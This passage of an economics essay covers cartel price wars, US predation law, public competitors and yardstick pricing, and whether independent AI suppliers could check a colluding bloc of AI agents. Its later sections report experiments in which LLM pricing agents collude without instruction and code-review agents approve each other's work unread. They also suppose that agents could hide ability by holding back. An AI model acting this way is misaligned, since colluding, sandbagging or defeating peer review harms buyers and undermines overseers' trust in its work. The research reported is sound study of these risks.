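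Even with the price wars, entry was not a bad investment. Spreckels earned about 18% a year, and Arbuckle Brothers stayed in the industry and made money. Doscher was the only entrant that lost money. It sold its refinery, which had cost $4 million including working capital, for $2.2 million. The trust had also let five small refiners enter between the wars, since driving them out would have cost it more than it was worth.

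After the second price war, independent refiners added new capacity about 40% more slowly than before. Genesove and Mullin think a reputation for predation contributed to this, but the trust had other protection. Most people who knew how to run a refinery were already in the industry, and the equipment was almost worthless for anything else. An industry with many capable newcomers would be harder to defend.

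### A price war that ended in a deal

German bromine producers fought a much longer war with Dow, an American chemical company. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, studied the records of the bromine cartel, whose American and European members colluded for most of the period from 1885 to 1914. When Dow began selling in Europe in 1905, the Germans responded with a price war that lasted 201 weeks. The price fell from 30 cents to 15 at the start and eventually reached 13, but Dow survived.

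Levenstein classes this as bargaining, though it looks like failed predation. The other producers had been reluctant to believe that Dow's costs were low, but they were convinced after Dow managed to keep selling at such prices for years. The producers then divided up the markets and reached a stable agreement. Levenstein's *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (1997) similarly describes the industry's severe price wars in general as attempts to force a new deal.

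The Germans may still have hoped to drive Dow out at first, since predation and hard bargaining can look the same until they end. Buyers got almost four years of cheap bromine before collusion resumed. The shipping wars also ended more often with the entrant joining the cartel than with it leaving the market. So a bloc can recoup some of the cost of a price war without driving anyone out, if the war persuades the entrant to accept a smaller share. In sugar this gain was small. Genesove and Mullin estimate that it gave the trust a return of at most 3.7% a year from Arbuckle Brothers.

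### What American courts require

The Supreme Court adopted much of the Chicago view in *Matsushita* (1986), in which the American television maker Zenith accused Japanese companies of conspiring to sell below cost. The Court wrote that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". It cited McGee and a 1971 study by Roland Koller, who examined 26 cases that ended in a finding of predation and judged the predation successful in only four. According to Kaplow and Shapiro, the Court overlooked a larger study that supported some legal restrictions. They also point out that many documented examples come from before 1911 or from other countries, so predation may be rare in modern America because the law deters it.

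In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about cigarettes, the Court set two requirements for condemning a low price. The price must be below some measure of the firm's incremental cost (the cost of producing additional units), and the firm must be likely to recoup its losses. The bloc in the running market charges 20, well above its unit cost of 10, so a court would not condemn it even if the outsiders never came back and the price rose to 55. If the bloc charged 4, its price would be below cost, but the plaintiff would still have to show that recoupment was likely.

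The main argument for such strict tests is that most price cuts are good for buyers. A firm that fears a lawsuit may keep its prices high, and American juries may sympathise with a small company that has lost to a big one. Kaplow and Shapiro accept that courts should be careful for these reasons, but doubt that a separate recoupment test helps. A firm that deliberately loses money presumably expects to earn it back, and probably understands its market better than a court does.

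Recoupment matters particularly for a group of firms. In *Brooke Group*, the plaintiff claimed that the cigarette makers would recoup their losses from low prices by keeping prices high together, but the Court was sceptical. Kaplow and Shapiro think the Court may have been wrong to doubt this, since researchers had already documented coordinated high pricing in the tobacco industry.

The cost test is also hard to apply. In a case decided in 2003, American Airlines had added flights on routes where it faced a new competitor, and the court asked whether fares covered the cost of those flights. But some of the passengers would otherwise have taken American's existing flights, so the added flights raised its revenue by less than the fares collected on them. The planes could probably also have earned money elsewhere. For a product that is expensive to develop but cheap to supply, such as software,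 a price can be above incremental cost and still be too low for a newcomer to recover its investment.

Scholars still disagree about how much weight the Chicago critique deserves. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, call McGee's article astonishingly influential and write that it seems to be a foundation of the Supreme Court's position. Giocoli (2022), in *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation*, argues that Chicago scholars' wider attack on monopoly law depended on discrediting the traditional story of predation.

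Some critics would instead ask whether the firm gave up profit in the short run, or whether it would have cut its price if this had not excluded a rival. The bloc that charges 20 would likely fail either test, because it gives up 450 a year for no reason other than to exclude a rival. The European Union's rules are somewhat closer to these tests. As Kaplow and Shapiro described them in 2007, a dominant firm can break the rules with a price that covers its variable costs but not its total costs, and separate proof of recoupment is not required.

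## Can governments create an outsider on purpose?

A price war cannot bankrupt a supplier whose losses the taxpayer covers, so a government may be able to create an outsider that a bloc cannot drive out. It could set up a competitor that adds supply and sells at a modest price, drawing customers away from the bloc. Or it could run a yardstick supplier, which may sell very little but still shows what the product should cost.

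### What a public competitor does to the price

Suppose that, in the running example, the bloc faces no private outsiders and charges 55. The government then builds a plant that can make 45 units at a cost of 10 each, and runs it at full capacity. The bloc's most profitable price falls to 32.5. A private owner of the same plant would choose to make only 30 units once it and the bloc had adjusted to each other, and the price would be 40.

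In 1966, William Merrill and Norman Schneider started the study of markets where public and private firms compete. According to *Mixed duopoly, privatization and the shadow cost of public funds* (Capuano and De Feo, 2006), the two proved that a public firm facing a group of colluding firms with limited capacity can lower the price and raise output while every firm still makes a profit.

The public plant may not have to run. Suppose it can make 34 units at a cost of 20 each. As with OPEC and shale, the bloc earns slightly more by charging 20 and keeping the plant idle than by sharing the market with it. A private owner would eventually scrap an idle plant, and the price would go back to 55. A government can keep paying for its upkeep, if voters accept spending money on a plant that produces nothing.

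A public firm can also do harm. Economists usually assume that it tries to maximise welfare (buyers' surplus plus the profits of all firms). It therefore expands output until its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. Its rivals respond by cutting back, and if costs rise with output, the public firm ends up making units that they could have made more cheaply. De Fraja and Delbono (1989) found in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* that with enough private firms, this waste outweighs the benefit of the lower price, so the public firm would do more good by maximising its own profit.

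Their result assumes that the private firms compete with one another. An example with four firms shows what collusion changes. The firms face demand of 100 − P, and each has a cost of ½*q*² for making *q* units.

| Three private firms | Fourth firm | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Maximises its own profit | 33.3 | 3,889 |
| Compete | Maximises welfare | 28.6 | 3,878 |
| Collude | Joins them | 55.6 | 3,210 |
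| Collude | Stays out and maximises its own profit | 44.4 | 3,580 |
| Collude | Stays out and maximises welfare | 36.4 | 3,554 |

When the other three firms collude, most of the gain comes from the fourth staying out of the collusion. The fourth firm's aim makes little difference to welfare, although buyers do much better if it pursues a public aim.

Poyago-Theotoky, in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, notes that there is a clear case for keeping the public firm public if it can commit to its output before the private firms choose theirs. Losses weaken the case for public ownership. Capuano and De Feo point out that taxes distort the economy, so covering a loss of 100 with taxes costs society more than 100.

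### Setting each firm's price by the others' costs

A government that buys from a few firms, or regulates them, often doesn't know what the product should cost. If it pays each firm its own costs, none of them has a reason to cut those costs. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. Medicare, the American health programme, did something very similar when it began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each type of diagnosis.

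Say three firms have unit costs of 10, 12 and 14, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other two.

| Firm | Its cost | Its price | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 11 | −3 |

If C cuts its cost to 10, its price stays at 11 and it earns 1 on each unit. C keeps the whole saving, so it has a strong incentive to cut costs. The cut also lowers A's price to 11 and B's to 10, which puts pressure on B to cut its own costs. Once all three have costs of 10, buyers pay 10.

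The weak point, which Shleifer himself warned about, is that the firms can agree not to keep their costs down. If all three let their costs rise to 20, each receives 20, and their managers have an easier life while buyers pay more.

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested how serious the problem is. They paired 58 students at Tilburg University and had each pair play 50 rounds. Each student ran a local monopoly and chose a unit cost between 0 and 25. High costs benefited the student up to a point, because the payoff included a reward for slack. In 16 pairs, each student could charge no more than the other's cost, as Shleifer's rule requires. In the other 13, each could charge no more than the average of their two costs.

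Shleifer's rule is better in theory. Students who considered only their own gain in each round would have chosen a cost of 4, the best level for society, compared with about 13 under the average rule. A colluding pair would have chosen 20 under either rule.

In the experiment, Shleifer's rule did worse than the average rule. By round 40 the average cost under Shleifer's rule had reached 18.4, and 56% of the pairs colluded perfectly in more than half the rounds, compared with fewer than 20% under the average rule. Welfare was 76% of the maximum under Shleifer's rule and 88% under the average rule.

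The likely reason is that Shleifer's rule leaves competing firms with so little profit. Each student would have earned 144 a round by competing and 400 by colluding, whereas under the average rule each would have earned 353 by competing. A high cost also signaled goodwill more clearly under Shleifer's rule, because it raised only the other student's price.

An experiment on pairs of students is a poor guide to an industry with ten firms. Potters and colleagues expect the two rules to become more alike as the number of firms grows, and coordination may also become harder. But a collusive bloc already coordinates, so a yardstick based only on its members' costs is nearly useless against it.

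An outsider can give the regulator a useful cost benchmark even when the other firms collude. Suppose firms A and B collude on costs of 20 per unit, but the third firm is a public plant that makes the product for 10. If the regulator pays each firm the average of the other two firms' costs, A and B each receive 15 and lose 5 on every unit. The regulator could also ignore A's and B's figures and pay them what the public plant spends.

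### The Navy's armour plant

The United States Navy tried several ways to create an outsider in the market for battleship armour. It bought its first armour from Bethlehem in 1887. Three years later, the navy secretary and the president persuaded a reluctant Carnegie company to build a second plant. According to *Armor Plate for the Navy*, an account that takes the manufacturers' side, the contract gave Carnegie the same prices as Bethlehem, so the government had paid for a second supplier without getting a lower price.

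In March 1897 Congress capped the price of armour at $300 a ton. Both companies declined to bid, then offered to supply it for $425. That July, Congress told the Navy to take steps towards its own factory if nobody would sell at the capped price, but the Navy did not get one for another two decades.

By 1914 there were three armour makers. *To Break the Armour Ring*, a newspaper report from that year, relays Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels's complaint that their tenders were often "identical to a cent". Daniels wanted a government plant to gauge the true cost of armour, according to Clio's *South Charleston Industrial Park (Formerly Naval Ordnance Plant)*.

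The threat alone had some effect. In 1916, while Congress was considering an $11 million plant, Bethlehem Steel offered to cut its price from $425 to $395 a ton for five years, even though steel prices were rising. It also offered to let the Federal Trade Commission set the price, and advertised against the plant in 3,257 newspapers.

Some of its objections were reasonable. The company said Britain was paying $503 a ton. The three private plants could make 32,000 tons a year, the Navy needed about 24,000, and the new plant would add another 20,000. Dividing the orders among more plants would raise the cost per ton. Bethlehem's president testified in 1917 that armour cost $315 a ton in a plant running at full capacity and $499 in one running at a third of capacity.

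Congress authorised the plant anyway, in August 1916. According to *Rendered Obsolete* (Salisbury, 2006), builders did not break ground for the armour works in South Charleston, West Virginia, until October 1918, and workers poured the first steel in February 1921. A year later the Navy stopped all work because the Washington Naval Treaty had limited the building of large warships. A maintenance crew of 35 looked after the plant for most of the next two decades.

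An idle plant should restrain prices if sellers believe it could start up, but this one evidently did not. The *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), by the Senate Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry, gives the bids for a 1930 order of turret armour. Carnegie bid $560 a ton, Bethlehem $670 and Midvale, the third maker, $690. By Carnegie's own figures, its profit on the contract was 57.9% of cost, and by 1934 it was asking $585. The committee also had evidence that the companies had consulted one another before accepting contracts in 1919.

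The threat was weak because restarting the plant was slow and expensive. When the government began reviving it in 1939, the first two contracts for the armour works came to $7 million, and a third, which tripled the size of the works, came to $45 million. Carnegie-Illinois Steel, part of the same group as one of the three makers the plant was meant to discipline, received these contracts and ran the works. The Navy sold the site in 1961 for $4.3 million. *Birch rod to arsenal* (Camp, 2002) concludes that the plant failed in its intended purpose.

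### A yardstick that kept working

The army's Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia was a more successful yardstick because it never stopped making shells and bidding for orders. In 1926 Midvale asked $69.75 for a six-inch shell and Frankford asked $31.74. On four orders that year, the government saved about $487,000 by buying from Frankford.

Private bids then came down. In 1926, Midvale had asked almost $27 for a five-inch anti-aircraft shell, nearly twice Frankford's price. By 1929 the gap had almost closed, with private and government bids for such shells both at about $9. The shells may not have been identical, and Frankford's own price had fallen too, so competition from the arsenal does not explain the whole drop.

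Other private firms could do the same job. Frankford almost always stayed out when Tredegar, an independent company, bid, and Tredegar often undercut the big steel firms heavily.

An industry can exploit a government yardstick, as cartridge makers did with Frankford Arsenal. They agreed to exchange cost figures with the arsenal, but took its figures and gave none back. In their own comparison, their prices averaged about 33% more than Frankford's costs, even with taxes, depreciation, interest and a profit added to those costs. In 1932 they gave a congressional committee older figures instead of this comparison, and proposed that Frankford stop making ammunition.

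### Electricity, aluminium and insulin

Franklin Roosevelt had worked under Daniels at the Navy, and as president he applied the yardstick idea to electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933, sold power from federal dams at low rates, and private companies nearby cut theirs. In 1939 the main private supplier in Tennessee gave up and sold its electricity system to the TVA and local public distributors for about $78 million. Today the TVA supplies about 10 million people.

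The TVA worked better as a competitor to private companies than as a yardstick for them. It could borrow cheaply, did not pay ordinary federal taxes, and had to decide how much of a dam's cost to charge to electricity and how much to flood control. Private companies could therefore fairly say they would never match its costs. Frankford's figures are more persuasive because they allow for such differences.

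The US government built aluminium factories that outsiders later took over, and then left the market. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium until 1941. During the Second World War the government paid for many new plants, most of which Alcoa ran, and afterwards leased and sold a large share of them to Reynolds and Kaiser. By 1950 Alcoa had about 51% of the country's capacity, Reynolds 31% and Kaiser 18%.

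The new companies lasted for decades, until Alcoa bought Reynolds in 2000, but it is less clear how much buyers benefited. The list price rose from 15 cents a pound in 1947 to about 17 cents in 1949, and the three firms generally charged similar prices. Breaking a monopoly into three firms that follow one another's prices may add capacity without adding much competition.

California's insulin programme is much newer. In 2023 the state signed a $50 million contract with Civica, a non-profit drug company, to supply insulin under the state's CalRx label. The state hoped to start sales in 2024, but the first product, a long-acting insulin, went on sale in January 2026 at a recommended price of no more than $55 for five pens.

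List prices had already fallen by then. In March 2023 the three big manufacturers, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, announced cuts of 70% or more on several insulins. The better explanation is probably a change in federal rules that was about to make high list prices very costly for the manufacturers, though California's plan may have added to the pressure. The programme has at least produced a supplier with a published price, but it is too early to say whether it will last.

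### Publicly funded AI models

A government worried about a bloc of AI agents could fund its own model. The clearest example is Switzerland's Apertus. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, as some companies do, and also the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

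Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Meta used roughly six times as many for its largest model of 2024. At its release, Apertus was broadly comparable with openly available models from the year before, and well behind the best commercial ones.

Larger projects pool money or rely on companies. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that began in 2025 with some 20 organisations, has a budget of €37.4 million, far less than the billions that leading companies spend. In 2025, South Korea chose five company-led teams, gave them access to chips and data, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. SK Telecom's team built a model with 519 billion parameters, though only a fraction of them are active at a time. The South Korean government funds these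 models more than it controls them, so they resemble the aluminium plants more than Frankford Arsenal.

The obvious objection to a public model is its cost. Keeping up with the leading companies would take billions a year, and most of the money would duplicate work they have already done. But every buyer benefits, including those who never use the public model. In the running example, buyers together gain almost 2,200 a year if an idle public plant brings the price down from 55 to 20, so they would still be better off if its upkeep cost them 2,000 in taxes. No single buyer would pay for that upkeep, which is the argument for the state paying.

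Capture is harder to deal with. At South Charleston, a steel company ended up running the plant. A government short of engineers might hire the bloc's agents to build, test or operate its model, and then learn only what they chose to report. It could reduce this risk by keeping its own staff and computers. It could also publish the training code and data, as the Swiss did, so that others can check the work.

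A public model may also arrive too late or fall behind. The armour plant took four and a half years to pour its first steel, and by then the Navy was about to stop building battleships. A government could avoid this delay by training models continuously, as Frankford kept making shells, but its models would probably still trail those of the leading companies.

A lagging public model can still serve as a loose yardstick, just as the idle plant held the bloc's price down to 20 but no lower. If a firm's agents do worse than a public model that ought to be weaker, the firm has reason to suspect that they are holding back. But the agents could match the public model and still hide any ability beyond it, and that gap grows as the public model falls further behind.

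## Have colluding algorithms and AI agents been tested against outsiders?

A government that pays for its own AI model is betting that an independent supplier would weaken a bloc of AI agents. Researchers have tested a similar idea only a few times. Most tests use pricing algorithms that collude for their owners' profit, and hardly any introduce a newcomer after collusion has formed.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

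*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated markets in which every seller used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table estimating how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. After every round, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged. It picks prices at random at first, then over time more often picks the one with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

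Each unit cost 1 to make. The products differed slightly, so two competing sellers would still have made a profit by charging about 1.47. If they had colluded perfectly, they would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit under perfect collusion.

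The average profit gain was 85% when two programs competed, 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs had also learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both prices gradually returned to the old level. The forced cut typically reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4%.

In one variation, an outside firm entered and left at random. Its chance of entering or leaving in any round was 0.1% or 0.01%, so it stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average and was present half the time. The profit gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable, but profits were still far above the competitive level.

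This outsider was another Q-learning program, so it could also learn to collude. It came and went throughout the learning period, so the others had plenty of time to adapt. Some of the fall in profits had little to do with competition, because the programs had larger tables to fill in and learned less well.

An outsider may disrupt collusion more if it arrives after the programs have finished learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which trained programs returned to competitive pricing when they met new opponents. The likely reason is that each program had learned to respond to one particular rival.

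### Petrol stations with and without the software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the study that linked pricing software to higher margins at German petrol stations, also offers a comparison with outsiders of a kind. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that choose such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used decisions made at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

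In a 2020 version of the study, Assad reported that where two stations competed, margins rose 28% if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had. Margins also did not rise at stations without a local competitor, so the software probably didn't raise margins just by setting prices better.

A single rival without the software was apparently enough to keep margins down. But that rival made up half the local market and had been there all along, so it is a poor guide to how a small newcomer would affect a large bloc. The result also doesn't show that such a rival can break up collusion, because collusion may never have started in those places.

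### Adding a third seller

Language models can set prices without a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that the models quickly reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 sellers competed for 300 rounds in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each saw past prices and its own earlier notes, and was told to maximize long-run profit. Small changes in the wording of these instructions greatly affected prices. Fish and colleagues traced the high prices partly to the models' tendency to avoid starting a price war.

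*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides the most direct test of an entrant so far. It repeated this experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then added a third seller that set a random price around 1.47 each round, regardless of the others' prices or its own profit.

Under the instructions that had produced collusion, the two models' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33. It went from above the competitive level in all seven runs to below it in all seven. Warning the models that someone was monitoring the market, or reducing their profits when they overcharged, had a smaller effect.

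Garra's collusion index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell from 0.57 to −0.37, but this exaggerates the change. Garra's figures imply that the gap between the competitive and the perfectly collusive price was about a third as wide with the entrant as without, so a small difference in price moved the index a lot.

Any third seller would have lowered the price somewhat, even without collusion to disrupt. Under a second set of instructions, with which the models had not colluded, adding the third seller lowered the price by about 0.11, from 1.40 to 1.29. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the 0.40 fall under the first instructions came from ordinary competition and the rest from the end of collusion, though this is a rough estimate from seven runs of one model. The models would also have earned more by charging slightly more, so the random prices may have confused them as well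 as disciplined them.

In another experiment, a third seller had the opposite effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets of two to five sellers, all using the same version of DeepSeek-R1 and instructed to care about future profit. Adding a third seller raised the average price from 1.80 to 2.00, and the price fell only when there were four or five sellers.

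Keppo and colleagues compared all these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added. In this kind of market it solves

*p* = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − *s*),

where *s* is each seller's share of potential buyers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts it at 1.33 for four sellers, and the formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

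| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

If Keppo and colleagues changed only the number of sellers, four sellers colluded about as strongly as two. Prices never settled with five sellers, and the table gives the lowest price in their last round, so they may have colluded more than that figure suggests.

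The third seller lowered prices in Garra's experiment and raised them in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different models, but the more obvious difference is that Garra's newcomer ignored the other sellers, while Keppo and colleagues' newcomer was a copy of them with the same instructions.

### Rivals with different aims or designs

Keppo and colleagues also kept the number of sellers at two and changed one of them. Two patient copies of the model charged a premium of 22% over the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one copy was told to maximize only the current round's profit, and to 7% when one copy had no access to its rival's past prices. Replacing one copy with a Q-learning program cut the premium to 2% if the program had finished learning and to 8% if it kept learning. Replacing one copy with a version of the model less than half its size barely changed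 the premium, which was 21%.

The short-sighted seller behaved much like an outsider under a price umbrella. In a typical run it charged about 1.60 while its patient rival charged 1.65. Buyers gained from the short-sighted seller's presence, but both prices were still well above the competitive price of 1.47.

Models from different companies do not reliably compete, either. Lee put four sellers in each market, using different mixes of the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and ran each mix 20 times for 200 rounds. On the profit measure that Calvano and colleagues used, markets with four Claude sellers scored 0.79, those with four Gemini sellers scored 0.72, and those with two of each scored 0.92. Markets with one model from each company scored 0.02, and half of those runs ended near the competitive outcome.

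A low score can be misleading, though. Four GPT sellers scored −0.15, but their average price was 2.62, well above the 2.05 that perfectly colluding sellers would have charged. They lost so many sales at these high prices that their profits were low, and buyers were worse off than under collusion.

In the mixed markets, Gemini sellers always opened with the highest price and earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers. This fits the theory that an outsider earns more than a cartel member. Undercutting was also fairly safe, since after the first 30 rounds Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about a fifth of the time. A seller that charges 1.50 while three others charge 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and reduces each of the others' profits to 0.08.

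An outsider that always charges slightly less than the bloc can end up charging high prices itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. When language models faced sellers using simple rules such as undercutting the rival, the models quickly learned to set a high price, and the sellers using those rules raised their prices too. An outsider that bases its price on its own costs would avoid this.

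### Replacing a colluder

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when a newcomer replaces one colluder, but in a code-review task rather than a market. Two agents checked each other's work on computer code. They were supposed to approve it only after reading the complete log of the other's work, but the logs ran to thousands of characters and each message could hold only 200. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and approving work without reading the full log usually earned them points. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents did this.

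Once collusion had formed, Cahyono replaced one agent with a model from a different company. If the agents could still earn points, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new, it formed in 38 of 90. The remaining colluder seems to have made it easier for the newcomer to join in.

In a separate test, a fresh copy of the same model replaced one agent and the rewards stopped. The newcomer never approved work without the log, though its partner still did so 56% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. So newcomers didn't join the collusion when they had nothing to gain from it.

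The agents in this game could not follow the rule and still get the work approved, so their behavior looks partly like a sensible workaround. Once Cahyono allowed complete logs, they almost never approved faulty work. Cahyono also tried two market versions, but new agents did not start out competing in them, so there was no competitive behavior to compare with.

### How many holdouts can change a group?

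A newcomer might also change how the others behave. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with groups of 24 to 48 copies of a language model. In each round, two agents met and each chose one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

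The researchers started with groups in which every agent used the same letter, then added agents that always chose the other one. The whole group switched once these committed agents made up a large enough share. That share was 2% in one case, or one agent in a group of 48, and 67% in another, which is a majority. It depended on the model and on which letter the group was using, because groups abandoned some letters more readily than others. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

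This matters for newcomers because collusion can also depend on what each member expects the others to do. If an AI agent holds back effort only because it expects the rest to do the same, a few agents that always work at full effort might change that expectation. But the newcomers would have to be as stubborn as the committed agents, because an ordinary newcomer to these groups would probably have adopted the letter the group already used.

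The experiment does not test a market, because the agents do equally well whichever letter they all use. A bloc that gives up collusion loses its margin, so its members have a reason to resist change, which these agents lacked. However, an outsider in a market can take the bloc's customers without persuading any member to stop colluding.

### Entry costs, crowds and buyers

None of the market experiments made a newcomer pay to enter. The outsider in Calvano and colleagues' simulation entered and left at no cost, and the one in Garra's would have stayed however little it earned. No seller could go bankrupt or be bought by another, so these experiments cannot show whether a bloc would drive newcomers out or buy them. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) still lists markets with entry and exit as a subject for future research.

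The markets were also small, with at most five sellers, partly because language models are slow to run. One run of 1,000 rounds took Keppo and colleagues two to three days. Nobody can tell from markets this small whether hundreds of agents would find it harder to collude, or whether one outsider among them would have any effect.

Finally, the buyers in these markets were formulas that turned prices into sales, so they could not pay for a rival seller. Garra's random seller comes closest to such a rival, but its prices were set by chance. Buyers who commissioned a rival could tell it to sell at cost and decide when it entered the market.

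## Can new AI models be made and run widely enough to act as outsiders?

Outside such experiments, a new AI supplier needs a developer to train it and computers to run it. As with AT&T's rivals, its ability to check the bloc depends on how much more work it could take on if the bloc's terms got worse. That in turn depends on training, copying and running the model. A developer trains the model once, which takes months and a lot of money. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing, but each running copy uses expensive chips for as long as it works.

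### What it costs to train a rival

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but figures are available for their total spending on computing. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

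These totals are far more than the cost of one model because they also include research and running models for customers. But a newcomer starts without income from customers. Anthropic's customers paid it $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about twice its computing bill.

An outsider can enter much more cheaply if it accepts being some way behind the leaders. The French company Mistral trained Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). If each chip cost $4 an hour to rent, the two-month run would have cost about $23 million, excluding salaries, data and earlier experiments. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights in late October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter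 Large 4 model* (2026).

Amazon (2026) tested Large 4 and other models on tasks from its own businesses. Large 4 solved 39%, about as many as Anthropic's previous-generation model, Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 41%, but far fewer than that model's successor, Opus 5.5, which solved 85%. This suggests that an experienced company can get within about one generation of the leaders for tens of millions of dollars. Amazon also found that Large 4, which Mistral calls the best open-weight model for coding, scored lower than several others on DeepSWE, a public coding test.

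Amazon ran these tests to promote its own open-weight model, Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026. Ergo solved 65% of the tasks. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo as part of a race to offer businesses much cheaper AI. But Amazon is an unusual outsider because it has also invested in Anthropic and rents computers to it. If Anthropic belonged to a bloc of AI companies, Amazon would gain from the bloc's high prices even while competing with the bloc.

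### How far behind the outsiders are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a proprietary model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, since the lag grows daily until the next release. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

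Other measures give similar results. China's open-weight models are four months behind, according to a Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the leaders by a year or less.

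The lag may also be shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras. In each, a leading company made an advance and the others worked out how to copy it. Open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. That trend rests on only two halvings, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

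These figures probably understate the gap for a buyer who needs an alternative to a bloc. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train for those tests. Kimi beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE by 78% to 71%, but lost by 59% to 85% on tasks that Amazon had kept out of its training data. However, Amazon chose those tasks itself, and its own model did better on them than any other open-weight model.

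### Falling costs

The cost of reaching any given level of AI capability is falling rapidly, which helps newcomers. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

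Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability, by 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If that is right, part of the early fall depends on competition that a bloc would try to stop. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors subsidise AI prices, so the real cost may have fallen less than prices have. Anthropic's revenue was twice its computing bill, which suggests that subsidies do not fully explain the fall in prices.

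Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, uses the same figures to argue that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' models also get cheaper at every level of capability. When prices fall 47% a quarter, an outsider that arrives three months late finds that the price for its level of capability has nearly halved.

Tabarrok's argument is about whether outsiders can take the leaders' customers, but outsiders can protect buyers without taking any. In the running example, outsiders who can supply any amount at 20 hold the bloc's price to 20 without selling anything. If their cost fell to 12, the bloc could charge no more than 12, however low its own cost was. This works only if outsiders could serve everyone who left the bloc.

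### Copying a model and putting it to work

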